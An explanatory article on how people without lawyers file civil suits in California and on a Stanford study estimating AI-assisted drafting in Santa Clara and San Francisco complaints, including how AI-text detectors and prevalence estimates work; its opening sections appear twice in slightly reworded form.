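# Self-represented litigants and AI-drafted lawsuits in Santa Clara and San Francisco courts, 2026

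## How does a person without a lawyer start a civil lawsuit in California?

A self-represented litigant is a person who takes part in a court case without a lawyer, also called "pro se" or, in California, "in pro per". Self-represented litigants write their own court papers. The first is the complaint, which starts a civil lawsuit by stating the facts, the legal claims and what the plaintiff (the person who sues) wants. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, some have used an AI model, a program that generates text on request, to write some or all of their papers. In November 2026, *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), reported signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the 2026 Santa Clara County complaints that Stanford researchers examined. *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People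 Without Lawyers*, from the public broadcaster KQED, reports the same for San Francisco, excluding debt collection cases.

Civil cases concern private rights rather than crimes. One party sues another to recover money or property, enforce a contract, or collect damages for an injury, according to Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Civil Division*. In California, nearly all of these cases begin in a superior court, which is a county's trial court.

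Suppose a tenant without a lawyer has moved out of an apartment in San Jose and wants $16,000 from her landlord. He kept her $3,000 deposit and ignored a leaking pipe, and the water ruined $7,000 worth of her furniture. He also never repaid the $6,000 she then spent on repairs.

### Choosing the court

A plaintiff can typically sue in the county where a defendant lives or where the parties were to carry out their contract, according to the Sacramento County Law Library's *Filing a Complaint to Start a Civil Lawsuit in California*. San Jose is in Santa Clara County, so the tenant can sue in that county's superior court even if her landlord has moved to Fresno.

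The type of case a person can file, and the filing fee, depend on the amount in dispute. Santa Barbara County Superior Court's *Civil Self-Help* lists the limits, which are the same in every county: up to $12,500 for small claims, up to $35,000 for a "limited" civil case, and above $35,000 for an "unlimited" one. Orange County Superior Court's *Civil Case Types* explains that cases that do not involve money also count as unlimited. The fees come from the Superior Court of California's *Statewide Civil Fee Schedule* (2026), in force since January 1.

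| | Amount in dispute | Fee to file | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small claims | Up to $12,500 (most businesses: $6,250) | $30 to $75; $100 for people who file very often | None at the hearing |
| Limited civil | Up to $35,000 | $225 up to $10,000, $370 above | Allowed |
| Unlimited civil | Over $35,000, or not about money | $435 ($450 in San Francisco) | Allowed |

Her $16,000 claim is too large for small claims court, but she could ask for $12,500 there and give up the rest. She would fill in a short claim form instead of writing a complaint, and the landlord could not bring a lawyer. *Small claims in California*, part of the California Courts self-help guide, gives a typical wait of one to two months for the trial. The drawback is that a plaintiff who loses in small claims cannot appeal, though a defendant can. The same guide describes an ordinary civil case as "much more challenging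 and expensive", particularly for someone without an attorney.

Suppose she wants the whole sum anyway. She then has a limited civil case, and she has to write a complaint.

### Writing the complaint

Every complaint needs at least one cause of action, a legal reason the defendant owes the plaintiff something. Each cause of action has elements, the points the plaintiff must prove to win. Breach of contract in California has four: a contract existed, the plaintiff did her part, the defendant broke the contract, and she lost something as a result. The tenant has to state that she had a lease, that she paid her rent, what the lease required the landlord to do about the pipe and the deposit, that he failed to do it, and what that cost her. She ends by asking the court to order him to pay her $16,000.

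Much of this work is research rather than writing. According to California Courts' *Fill out forms to sue someone*, a complaint that omits necessary points is easier for the defense to attack, and the case may never reach trial. She also has to research the deadlines, because missing one usually ends the case. Sacramento County Law Library lists a limit of four years to sue on a written contract but three for damage to belongings, so her claim for the furniture expires before her claim on the lease. If her landlord were a public agency, she would first have to file a claim with the agency, typically within six months or less.

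For a few common kinds of dispute, the Judicial Council, the policy-making body of California's courts, publishes fill-in-the-blanks templates. A complaint made from one is called a form complaint. One template covers contracts and another covers personal injury and property damage. The plaintiff attaches a further sheet for each cause of action, such as breach of contract, fraud or general negligence. The sheets have headings and boxes for the required points, so they work as a checklist. The deposit and the repair bill fit the contract template well enough. But if the tenant also wants to claim that the apartment was unfit to live in, or that the landlord punished her for complaining, there is no sheet for it. She must then draft without a template, on "pleading paper" with 28 numbered lines to the page, and has no checklist to help her notice a missing element. She may also draft this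 way where a template exists, although California Courts recommends the template as usually the easiest way.

Either way, she seldom needs to cite earlier court decisions. The state's Code of Civil Procedure requires a statement of the facts "in ordinary and concise language" and a demand for relief. A plaintiff may name a statute, such as the one on security deposits, but arguments from precedent come later, in motions (requests for a judge to decide something during the case).

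### Filing, paying and serving

The plaintiff files two standard forms with the complaint: a summons, which notifies the landlord of the suit, and a civil case cover sheet, which identifies the type of case for the clerk. Some courts add local forms. The clerk stamps the papers, opens a file and assigns a case number.

The tenant owes a $370 fee at this point. She can ask the court to waive it if she receives public benefits, has a low income, or cannot afford both the fee and her household's basic needs, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Information Sheet on Waiver of Superior Court Fees and Costs* (2026). Under the Judicial Council's *Request to Waive Court Fees*, she may still have to pay if her finances improve during the case, and the court has a lien for the waived fees on any settlement of $10,000 or more. A settlement that large could easily happen in a $16,000 dispute.

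The next step is service, the formal delivery of the papers to the defendant. The tenant cannot do this herself. Sacramento County Law Library's *Steps in a Lawsuit* explains that she needs a process server, the sheriff or another person outside the case. A friend over 18 can do it. Whoever serves the papers must usually hand them to the landlord directly.

The landlord then usually has 30 days to respond. If he does nothing, the tenant can ask for a default, a decision made without his side. If he files an answer, he denies her claims or gives his own account of them, and he also pays $370. According to Contra Costa County Superior Court's *Limited Jurisdiction Civil Court Cases (Up To $35,000)*, a person may appear without a lawyer in a civil case, but a corporation may not. So if a corporation owns the building, it will need a lawyer to respond to the complaint, even if the tenant has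 none.

After the defendant answers, the two sides collect evidence from each other, which usually takes longest. They then go to trial unless they settle. California Courts tells plaintiffs to expect at least a year. Most motions cost another $60, and a motion for summary judgment, which asks the judge to decide the case without a trial, costs $500. A plaintiff who wins has to collect the money herself, according to California Courts' *Steps to sue someone*.

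### How a defendant attacks a weak complaint

If the tenant writes three pages about the leak and the landlord's rudeness but never mentions the lease, the landlord can respond with a demurrer, an objection that the complaint, even if true, gives no sufficient legal reason to sue him. A demurrer "questions only the legal sufficiency of the allegations", according to Sacramento County Law Library's *Responding to a Lawsuit*; whether she can prove them is decided later. The defendant can use a demurrer to challenge the whole complaint or a single cause of action, including on the ground that the suit was filed after the deadline.

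The two sides must first try to settle the point in person or by phone. The landlord's lawyer must identify the causes of action he thinks are defective and give legal support for that view. She must then give legal support for her complaint or explain how she could fix it, according to a summary of the rule in the California Globe. This is probably the first stage at which many self-represented plaintiffs need to know the law as well as the facts.

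If they disagree, the landlord files the demurrer with a memorandum of legal argument. Terms.Law's *Lawsuit Response Demurrer* says the memorandum cites cases for each cause of action being challenged. She can file a written opposition before the hearing, but there is generally no template for one, and California Courts' *Motions and cross-complaints* warns that writing or answering a motion usually takes a lot of legal research.

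A plaintiff who loses at this stage can often continue the case, because judges commonly allow an amended complaint and the fee schedule sets no charge for an ordinary one. The second version may be stronger than the first, which is one reason California Courts advises defendants to get legal help before choosing this route. Rewording the complaint won't fix a missed deadline, however. If drafting help makes a difference at all, it would probably show at this stage, because the judge rules on the text of the complaint and has heard no evidence.

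As a self-represented party, the tenant is entitled to "the same, but no greater, consideration" as anyone else, according to Sacramento County Superior Court's *Starting a Civil Case*.

### Why people go without a lawyer

Unlike people charged with a crime, people in most civil matters have no right to a lawyer. The State Bar of California includes housing, employment, divorce and child custody among these matters. Anyone who cannot afford a lawyer must find free help from legal aid or a court self-help center, or handle the case alone.

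Many people who could pay a lawyer something still can't find one to take their case. *Is GenAI revolutionizing court filings?*, from the National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that does research for American courts, gives the example of a homeowner who loses $25,000 to a contractor who never starts work, and judges that sum probably too small to interest an attorney. The tenant has only $16,000 at stake. A lawyer charging $400 an hour would use that up in forty hours, and her case may run for a year.

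The latest official figures on how often this happens come from a survey of more than 6,000 Californians in 2024, which the State Bar ran with NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. According to the State Bar of California's *2024 justice gap study shows growing unmet legal needs*:

- Nearly three-quarters of households had at least one civil legal problem in the past year.
- Californians sought legal help for 18% of their problems, and for 29% of those that substantially affected their lives.
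- For 85% of problems they got no legal help or not enough.
- Where people did speak to a lawyer, they heard for one problem in five that the case was valid but not financially worthwhile for the lawyer to take.
- 27% said that worry about the cost had kept them from seeking help.

The one-in-five figure is the most informative for the tenant because it covers people with good claims who had already reached a lawyer's office, but I would not rely on the apparent trend.

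## How does a person without a lawyer start a civil lawsuit in California?

A self-represented litigant, also called "pro se" or, in California, "in pro per", is a person who takes part in a court case without a lawyer. Self-represented litigants write their own court papers, starting with the complaint, which opens a civil lawsuit by stating the facts, the legal claims and what the plaintiff (the person who sues) wants. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, some have had an AI model, a program that generates text on request, do part or all of the writing. *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, published in November 2026 by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County. *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially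 for People Without Lawyers*, an article by the public broadcaster KQED, reports the same for San Francisco, excluding debt collection cases.

Civil cases concern private rights rather than crimes. One party sues another to recover money or property, enforce a contract or collect damages for an injury, according to Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Civil Division*. In California, nearly all of these cases begin in a superior court, the trial court of a county.

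Suppose a tenant without a lawyer has moved out of an apartment in San Jose and wants $16,000 from her landlord. He kept her $3,000 deposit and never repaid the $6,000 she spent on repairs after he ignored a leaking pipe. The water also ruined $7,000 worth of her furniture.

### Choosing the court

A plaintiff can typically sue in the county where a defendant lives or where the parties were to carry out their contract, according to Sacramento County Law Library's *Filing a Complaint to Start a Civil Lawsuit in California*. San Jose is in Santa Clara County, so the tenant can sue in the superior court there even if her landlord has moved to Fresno.

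The type of case a person can file and the filing fee depend on the amount of money sought. Santa Barbara County Superior Court's *Civil Self-Help* lists the limits, which are the same in every county: up to $12,500 for small claims, up to $35,000 for a "limited" civil case, and anything above that for an "unlimited" one. Cases that do not involve money also count as unlimited, according to Orange County Superior Court's *Civil Case Types*. The fees below come from the Superior Court of California's *Statewide Civil Fee Schedule* (2026), in force since January 1.

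| | Amount in dispute | Fee to file | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small claims | Up to $12,500 (most businesses: $6,250) | $30 to $75; $100 for people who file very often | None at the hearing |
| Limited civil | Up to $35,000 | $225 up to $10,000, $370 above | Allowed |
| Unlimited civil | Over $35,000, or not about money | $435 ($450 in San Francisco) | Allowed |

Her $16,000 claim is too large for small claims court, but she could ask for $12,500 there and give up the rest. She would fill in a short claim form instead of writing a complaint, and the landlord could not bring a lawyer. *Small claims in California*, part of the California Courts' self-help guide, gives a typical wait of one to two months for the trial. The drawback is that she could not appeal if she lost, though the landlord could. The same guide describes an ordinary civil case as "much more challenging and expensive",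 particularly for someone without an attorney.

Suppose she wants the whole sum anyway. She then has a limited civil case, and she has to write a complaint.

### Writing the complaint

Every complaint needs at least one cause of action, meaning a legal reason the defendant owes the plaintiff something. Each cause of action has elements, which are the points the plaintiff must prove to win. Breach of contract in California has four: a contract existed, the plaintiff did her part, the defendant broke the contract, and she lost something as a result. The tenant therefore has to state that she had a lease and paid her rent. She also has to state what the lease required the landlord to do about the pipe and the deposit, that he failed to do it, and what that cost her. She ends the complaint by asking the court to order the landlord to pay her $16,000.

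Much of the work of preparing a complaint is research. According to California Courts' *Fill out forms to sue someone*, a complaint that omits the right points is easier for the defense to attack and may never reach trial. She also has to research the deadlines, because missing one usually ends the case. Sacramento County Law Library lists four years to sue on a written contract but three for damage to belongings, so her claim for the furniture may expire before her claim on the lease. If her landlord were a public agency, she might first have to file a claim with the agency, typically within six months or less.

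For a few common kinds of dispute, the Judicial Council, the policy-making body of California's courts, publishes fill-in-the-blanks templates called form complaints. One covers contracts and another covers personal injury and property damage. The plaintiff attaches a separate sheet for each cause of action, such as breach of contract, fraud or general negligence, and the headings and boxes on these sheets also serve as a checklist. The deposit and the repair bill fit the contract template well enough. But there is no sheet for claiming that the apartment was unfit to live in, or that the landlord punished the tenant for complaining. To make either claim, she must write it herself on "pleading paper" with 28 numbered lines to the page, without a checklist to help her notice a missing element. She may also draft her own complaint where a template exists, although California Courts recommends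 the template as usually the easiest way.

A plaintiff seldom needs to cite earlier court decisions in her complaint. The state's Code of Civil Procedure requires the complaint to state the facts "in ordinary and concise language" and demand relief. She may name a statute, such as the one on security deposits, but she argues from precedent later, in motions (requests that a judge decide something during the case).

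### Filing, paying and serving

The person suing files two standard forms with the complaint: a summons, which officially notifies the landlord of the suit, and a civil case cover sheet, which the clerk uses to identify the type of case. Some courts add their own forms. The clerk stamps the papers, opens a file and assigns a case number.

The tenant owes $370 at this point. She can ask the court to waive it if she receives public benefits, has a low income, or cannot cover both the fee and her household's basic needs, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Information Sheet on Waiver of Superior Court Fees and Costs* (2026). Under the terms of the Judicial Council's *Request to Waive Court Fees*, she may still have to pay if her finances improve during the case, and if she settles for $10,000 or more, the court has a lien on the settlement for the fees it waived. A settlement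 that large could easily happen in a $16,000 dispute.

The tenant must then have the papers formally delivered to the defendant, a step called service. She cannot do this herself. According to Sacramento County Law Library's *Steps in a Lawsuit*, she can pay a process server or the sheriff, or find a helper who has no part in the case. A friend over 18 can do it. Whoever serves the papers must usually hand them directly to the landlord.

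The landlord then usually has 30 days to respond. If he does nothing, she can ask for a default, which is a decision made without his side. If he files an answer, he denies her claims or gives his own account of them, and he pays $370 too. A corporation, unlike a person, may not appear in a civil case without a lawyer, according to Contra Costa County Superior Court's *Limited Jurisdiction Civil Court Cases (Up To $35,000)*. So if a corporation owns the building, it will need a lawyer to respond to the complaint the tenant filed without one.

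After the defendant files an answer, the two sides collect evidence from each other, which is usually the longest stage, and go to trial unless they settle. A lawsuit can last a year or more, according to California Courts. Most motions cost another $60 to file, and a motion for summary judgment, which asks the judge to decide the case without a trial, costs $500. A plaintiff who wins still has to collect the money herself, according to California Courts' *Steps to sue someone*.

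### How a defendant attacks a weak complaint

If the tenant writes three pages about the leak and the landlord's rudeness but never mentions the lease, the landlord can respond with a demurrer. This is an objection that the complaint gives no sufficient legal reason to sue him, even if all the facts in it are true. A demurrer "questions only the legal sufficiency of the allegations", according to Sacramento County Law Library's *Responding to a Lawsuit*, so the tenant doesn't have to prove them at this stage. The landlord can object to all or part of the complaint, and he can also use a demurrer against a suit filed after the deadline.

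The two sides must generally first try to settle the point in person or by phone. The landlord's lawyer must identify the causes of action he thinks are defective and give legal support. The plaintiff must give legal support for her complaint or explain how she could fix it, according to a summary of the rule in the California Globe. This is probably the first time many self-represented plaintiffs need to know the law as well as the facts.

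If they disagree, the landlord files the demurrer with a memorandum of legal argument. According to Terms.Law's *Lawsuit Response Demurrer*, the memorandum cites cases for each cause of action the demurrer challenges. She can file a written opposition before the hearing. There is generally no template for one, and California Courts' *Motions and cross-complaints* warns that writing or answering a motion usually takes a lot of legal research.

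A plaintiff who loses at this stage can often continue the case, because judges commonly allow the complaint to be amended. The fee schedule sets no charge for an ordinary amended complaint, and the second version may be stronger than the first. Better wording will not fix a missed deadline, however. If drafting help makes a difference anywhere, it should be at this stage, because the judge is ruling on the text of the complaint and has heard no evidence.

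Self-represented parties receive "the same, but no greater, consideration" as other parties, according to Sacramento County Superior Court's *Starting a Civil Case*, so the tenant gets no allowance for inexperience.

### Why people go without a lawyer

Criminal defendants have a right to a lawyer, but people in most civil cases do not. The State Bar of California, which licenses the state's attorneys, lists housing, employment, divorce and child custody among the civil matters without that right. Anyone who cannot afford a lawyer must find free help from legal aid or a court self-help center, or handle the case alone.

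Many people who could pay a lawyer something still can't find one to take their case. In *Is GenAI revolutionizing court filings?*, the National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that does research for American courts, gives the example of a homeowner who loses $25,000 to a contractor who never starts work, a sum it judges probably too small to interest an attorney. The tenant has less at stake, and a lawyer who charged $400 an hour would use up her entire $16,000 in forty hours.

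The latest official figures on unmet need come from a survey of more than 6,000 Californians, which the State Bar ran in 2024 with NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. According to the State Bar of California's *2024 justice gap study shows growing unmet legal needs*:

- Nearly three-quarters of households had at least one civil legal problem in the past year.
- Californians sought legal help for 18% of their problems, and for 29% of those that substantially affected their lives.
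- For 85% of problems they got no legal help or not enough.
- Where people did speak to a lawyer, they heard for one problem in five that the case was valid but not financially worthwhile for the lawyer.
- 27% said they had been too worried about the cost to seek help.

The one-in-five figure comes closest to the tenant's situation because it covers people with good claims who had already talked to a lawyer. The trend since the State Bar's first study, in 2019, is less certain. The share of households with a problem rose from 55% to nearly 75%, and the share of problems for which people sought help fell from 32% to 18%, but the State Bar refined its survey between the studies, which may explain some of the change.

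These figures count problems, most of which never reach a judge, so they do not show what share of Californians go to court alone. Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025) puts the number of civil cases nationwide at 20 million a year, with at least one side lacking a lawyer in 75% of them. The side without a lawyer is often the defendant in a debt or eviction case, who may never respond. The tenant belongs to a different and presumably much smaller group, people who sue without a lawyer.

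### What a chatbot adds

A chatbot changes only the writing step. Researchers at the National Center for State Courts gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed, three plain sentences about the homeowner and her contractor and asked for a court petition. It produced what they call a "decent petition", with blanks for the names, which she could file after minor changes. That is one example, and no judge ruled on it. Still, the tenant could type in a paragraph about the leak and the deposit and within minutes have a document with numbered allegations, named causes of action and a demand for $16,000. California Courts' *Using AI?* (2025), a leaflet for the public, accepts this use but leaves the user responsible for every error. Some are hard for a layperson to spot. A model may apply another state's law or accept a mistaken assumption in the question, according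 to Alameda County Law Library's *AI Generated Court Document Next Steps* (2026). It can also invent court decisions. This is less of a risk in a complaint, which seldom cites any, than in an opposition to a demurrer, where a made-up case could lead to a fine or the loss of the lawsuit.

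## What did the Stanford study find in Santa Clara and San Francisco?

For their 2026 paper *Detection Objection*, researchers at Stanford HAI and the university's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) collected complaints from county courts and tracked signs of AI-assisted drafting in four state courts. Stanford HAI reports that the share of complaints with such signs in Santa Clara County rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026.

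According to KQED, the researchers describe their study as the first to attempt this in state trial courts, which handle nearly all of the country's cases. Earlier studies looked at federal courts. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* notes that the first recommendation in one of them was to repeat the study with state court data.

The researchers examined only complaints, not motions or oppositions, so the results cover people who sue, like the tenant, but not people who defend a debt or eviction case without a lawyer. The study presumably excludes small claims plaintiffs too, since they don't write complaints.

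### What counts as a sign of AI

The researchers could not observe who had used a chatbot, so they inferred it from the text. They compared the complaints with nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had flagged fake citations, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026), and with a set of filings from before ChatGPT. They report the share of complaints that resemble the first group more than the second. Stanford HAI calls these estimates conservative, but it also reports that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. The reliability of the "more than a third" estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the researchers' method is sound.

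The study did not measure which AI tool people used or how much of the drafting it did, and even a perfect detector would not show either. A complaint may show signs of AI whether a tenant filed a chatbot's draft unchanged or a lawyer used a model to polish his own draft.

Other uses of AI leave little or no trace. Dan Ho, a Stanford law professor and co-author of the study, told reporters that many self-represented litigants now use AI instead of searching the internet or going to the library. Someone who asks a chatbot about filing deadlines and then writes the complaint herself would probably not be counted. The number of plaintiffs who used AI could well be higher than the number whose complaints show it.

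The study did not measure the quality of the complaints or what happened to the cases. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford HAI policy fellow who did not work on the study, told reporters that AI use alone implies nothing about quality.

The researchers also did not measure the plaintiffs' incomes, so the study does not show whether AI use is high among people who cannot afford a lawyer. Some of these plaintiffs are surely poor. Others may have had the money but found, like the tenant, that no lawyer would want a claim of that size, and some may have preferred to handle the case themselves.

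### The two counties

Stanford HAI reports "more than a third" for Santa Clara alone. KQED gives the same figure for Santa Clara and San Francisco jointly, which could mean either that each county is above a third or that the two are above a third when combined. In the second case, San Francisco could be below a third. For example, if Santa Clara were at 37% and San Francisco at 31%, two equally large samples would average 34%.

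Focal News reports separate figures for people with and without lawyers only in Santa Clara. San Francisco's self-represented plaintiffs may use AI just as much, but the Santa Clara figures are not evidence that they do.

| | Santa Clara | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| All complaints, 2022 | Near zero | No separate figure |
| All complaints, 2026 | More than a third | More than a third, jointly with Santa Clara |
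| Self-represented, 2024 | 19% | No separate figure |
| Self-represented, 2026 | 72% | No separate figure |
| Lawyers, 2026 | About a third | No separate figure |

The 2026 figures cover only part of the year, since the study came out in November.

The joint figure excludes debt collection cases. A likely reason is that they would outweigh the rest. The plaintiff is typically a bank or a company that buys unpaid debts, and its lawyers file large numbers of nearly identical complaints from a template. Researchers can learn little from such text about how people draft a lawsuit, and it contains little that a detector can use.

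The exclusion could greatly affect the headline number. Suppose debt collection made up 40% of a court's complaints and none of them showed signs of AI. A 37% rate among the other complaints would then be only 22% of all complaints. So it would be wrong to say that AI helped write a third of all civil lawsuits in these counties. The 72% would probably change much less, because a corporation needs a lawyer to sue and few individuals go to court to collect consumer debts.

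### People without lawyers

Among self-represented plaintiffs in Santa Clara, the share of complaints with signs of AI rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to Focal News. About a third of lawyers' complaints now show signs of AI.

People who would have sued anyway may have started using AI, or AI may have brought in plaintiffs who would not otherwise have sued. New plaintiffs alone could not easily account for the whole rise. Out of a hypothetical 100 self-represented complaints in 2024, 19 would be AI-assisted and 81 would not. If the number without AI had stayed at 81 and every additional complaint had been AI-assisted, the total would have had to reach about 289 for the AI-assisted share to hit 72%. Unless self-represented complaints nearly tripled in two years, a good part of the increase must come from AI use by the kind of people who were already suing.

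The 72% is far above the one comparable federal figure. *The New Pro Se* (2026), which uses a different detection method, puts the share at a net 13.9% of the self-represented federal complaints it analyzed. That figure averages the whole period since AI tools became widespread and stops at fiscal year 2025, so the fairer comparison is with Santa Clara's 19% for 2024, which is not much higher.

The federal figure also excludes form complaints, and Santa Clara's 72% may as well. A plaintiff who ticks boxes on the Judicial Council's contract template produces little text for a detector to score. If the 72% excludes form complaints, it describes only self-represented plaintiffs who didn't use a template, and the rate among all self-represented plaintiffs would be lower.

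### Who files most of the AI-assisted complaints?

People without lawyers use AI to draft complaints at a higher rate than lawyers do, so KQED's headline that AI is drafting more lawsuits "especially for people without lawyers" is true of the rates. But lawyers file far more complaints overall, so they almost certainly file most of the AI-assisted ones in Santa Clara.

The published percentages allow a rough estimate of how many more. The overall share has to lie between the lawyers' rate and the self-represented rate, and its position between them depends on how many complaints each group files. If self-represented people file a fraction *s* of all complaints, then:

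overall share = 72% × *s* + 33% × (1 − *s*)

so that

*s* = (overall share − 33%) ÷ (72% − 33%)

"More than a third" is not an exact number. If the overall share is 37%, then *s*, the share of complaints filed by self-represented people, is 4 ÷ 39, or about 10%. Out of 1,000 complaints, self-represented people would file about 103, and 74 of those would show signs of AI. Lawyers would file the other 897, and 296 of those would show signs of AI. Lawyers would therefore account for about four out of five complaints with signs of AI.

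This is an illustration, and it is sensitive to the starting figure:

| Overall AI-assisted share | Self-represented share of all complaints | Self-represented share of AI-assisted complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 5% | 11% |
| 37% | 10% | 20% |
| 40% | 18% | 32% |

The result depends just as much on the lawyers' rate, which is also rounded, to "about a third". If the overall share stays at 37%, a lawyers' rate of 31% would raise self-represented litigants' share of the AI-assisted complaints to 28%, and a rate of 35% would lower it to 11%. The calculation also assumes that all three percentages describe the same set of complaints.

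The 10% figure is at least plausible. According to *Pro Se Automation*, people without lawyers long accounted for about 11% of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' suits, and for 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. If Santa Clara matched the higher figure, just under 40% of all complaints would be AI-assisted, and self-represented people would have filed about three in ten of those.

For self-represented litigants to file half of Santa Clara's AI-assisted complaints, they would have to file about 31% of all complaints, and the overall AI-assisted share would be about 45%. People would be unlikely to describe 45% as "more than a third", so it is fairly safe to conclude that lawyers file most of the county's AI-assisted complaints, although the exact split is uncertain.

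Lawyers also account for most of the growth since 2022. The share of complaints that were AI-assisted started near zero, so nearly all of the 2026 share is growth, and in the 37% example lawyers account for about 30 of the 37 percentage points. The rate rose most steeply among people without lawyers, but a court that wrote rules on AI drafting only for them would miss most AI-assisted complaints.

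## How can researchers tell that a complaint was written with AI?

Nobody can establish with certainty from style alone that a chatbot helped write a particular complaint. But researchers can estimate what share of a large set of complaints was AI-assisted if they know how often their AI detector errs on that kind of text. An AI detector is software that scores how closely a text resembles AI writing. The Stanford researchers name two, the commercial detector Pangram and the related EditLens, whose models anyone can download. Stanford HAI reports that both either failed to detect AI in court filings or needed extensive tuning.

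### How a detector scores a text

Pangram and EditLens are classifiers, which are language models trained on many texts of known origin to give scores that separate human writing from AI writing. EditLens also has a middle class for texts that a person wrote and an AI model then edited. One version counts scores below 0.16 as human, 0.16 to 0.63 as AI-edited and anything higher as AI-generated, according to *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026). The scores don't come from a fixed list of telltale words, so a user can't easily find out why one complaint got 0.2 and another 0.7.

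Other detectors, such as Binoculars, need no labeled examples. Binoculars uses two language models to measure how unlikely the words of a text are, and compares the result with how unlikely one model's predictions are according to the other. AI models tend to pick likely words, so Binoculars classifies a text with few unlikely words as AI-written. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used both an open Pangram model and Binoculars on millions of webpages, because two such different methods are less likely to make the same mistake.

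With either kind, someone has to choose a threshold, the score at which a text counts as AI-written. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, define the two errors that depend on this choice:

false positive rate = share of human-written texts that score at or above the threshold

false negative rate = share of AI-written texts that score below it

Raising the threshold reduces the number of human writers wrongly flagged but lets more AI text through. The choice hardly matters if human and AI texts receive very different scores. Jabarian and Imas, economists at the University of Chicago, ran Pangram on 1,992 passages written by people before 2020 and on imitations of them by four AI models. It made essentially no errors of either kind on medium and long passages. But the passages came from news stories, blogs, novels, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews,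 none of which closely resembles a complaint.

### Why legal writing is harder

Stanford HAI explains that lawyers use a narrower vocabulary than other writers and repeat the same boilerplate, which gives a detector less evidence. A complaint might allege that "Defendant is, and at all relevant times was, the owner of the premises." That sentence is the same whether a lawyer copied it or a chatbot produced it. In the tenant's complaint, perhaps only the paragraphs about the pipe, the furniture and the landlord's excuses would be in anyone's own words. Detector companies may also have trained their products on little or no legal text.

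This helps explain why one detector could flag anywhere from 10% to 98% of Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. The threshold is the most obvious setting that could cause this. Suppose most complaints score between 0.3 and 0.6, whether or not they were written with AI. A threshold of 0.65 would then flag few of them and a threshold of 0.25 nearly all, and a researcher would learn almost nothing about AI use from either count.

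Detectors have the same problem with other unfamiliar text. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a test on Kazakh, found that one freely available detector flagged 81.4% of human-written passages as AI. Detectors with extra training on Kazakh quite reliably scored AI passages higher than human ones, but their thresholds for flagging a passage were poorly set. Visokay and colleagues set the open Pangram model's threshold to give 1% false positives on English test texts. On real webpages from before 2022, when the web contained very little AI text, the same threshold flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language.

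A threshold that works on one kind of text may be useless on another, even where the scores still contain information. Researchers can recover that information by calibrating the scores against texts of known origin, which must be the same kind of text as those they want to measure.

### The Stanford method

The researchers therefore needed court filings that they knew were written with AI and others that they knew were written by people. For the AI examples, they used the nearly 1,000 filings with fake citations from a database that the legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains. AI models often invent court decisions, and people seldom do. The researchers chose real filings over mock complaints from a chatbot because real litigants may prompt, cut and paste in ways that a researcher would not imitate.

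The researchers used filings from before ChatGPT as known human text and carefully chose controls. Such controls typically match the AI texts in other respects, such as document type, so that a detector can't score well just by distinguishing a legal brief from a complaint. The researchers call the whole collection PhantomDocket, a benchmark that anyone can use to test how well a detector works on court filings.

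The last part of the method is ScoreMix, which calibrates a detector's scores against the known AI and human texts and estimates the prevalence among new filings. The name suggests a mixture model, a standard statistical tool for this kind of problem. In general, a mixture estimate goes like this:

1. Run the detector on the known AI texts and record how their scores are spread.
2. Do the same with the known human texts.
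3. Run it on the new complaints, whose origin is unknown.
4. Find the blend of the first two spreads that best reproduces the third.

In symbols, if *p* is the prevalence, then at every score:

share of new complaints = *p* × share of AI texts + (1 − *p*) × share of human texts

The estimate is the value of *p* that best fits the whole range of scores, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a threshold or decide whether any single complaint is AI-written.

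Other researchers had already estimated AI use across whole collections of documents without judging each one. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) reports one such estimate, that 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for AI conferences was AI-modified shortly after ChatGPT's release.

### From flagged complaints to prevalence

A simpler correction uses only the share of complaints above a threshold. The flagged complaints consist of the AI texts that the detector caught and the human texts that it flagged by mistake. If the true positive rate is the share of AI texts that it catches, then:

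share flagged = prevalence × true positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

Solving for the prevalence gives:

prevalence = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 40% of a county's complaints and catches 90% of AI texts. If its false positive rate is 2%, the estimated share written with AI is 38 ÷ 88, or 43%. If the rate is 15%, the estimate is 25 ÷ 75, or 33%. The first estimate is higher than the flagged 40% because the detector misses some AI texts, and the second is lower because many flags are mistakes.

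The same formula shows how a detector that flags 10% of complaints on one setting and 98% on another could still support a sound estimate. All the error rates in this table are invented, and the true prevalence is one third throughout.

| Setting | Complaints flagged | AI texts caught | Human texts flagged | Estimated prevalence | Estimate if one more human text in 100 is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
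| Strict | 10% | 30% | 0% | 33% | 31% |
| Middle | 40% | 90% | 15% | 33% | 32% |
| Loose | 98% | 100% | 97% | 33% | 0% |

All three settings give the right estimate if the researcher knows the error rates exactly. The last column shows the estimate when the false positive rate is raised by one percentage point and the share of flagged complaints stays the same. The estimate barely changes on the strict and middle settings, but it falls to zero on the loose one. On that setting the detector flags nearly everything, and it flags AI-written complaints only three percentage points more often than others, so a small error in either rate can make the estimate useless.

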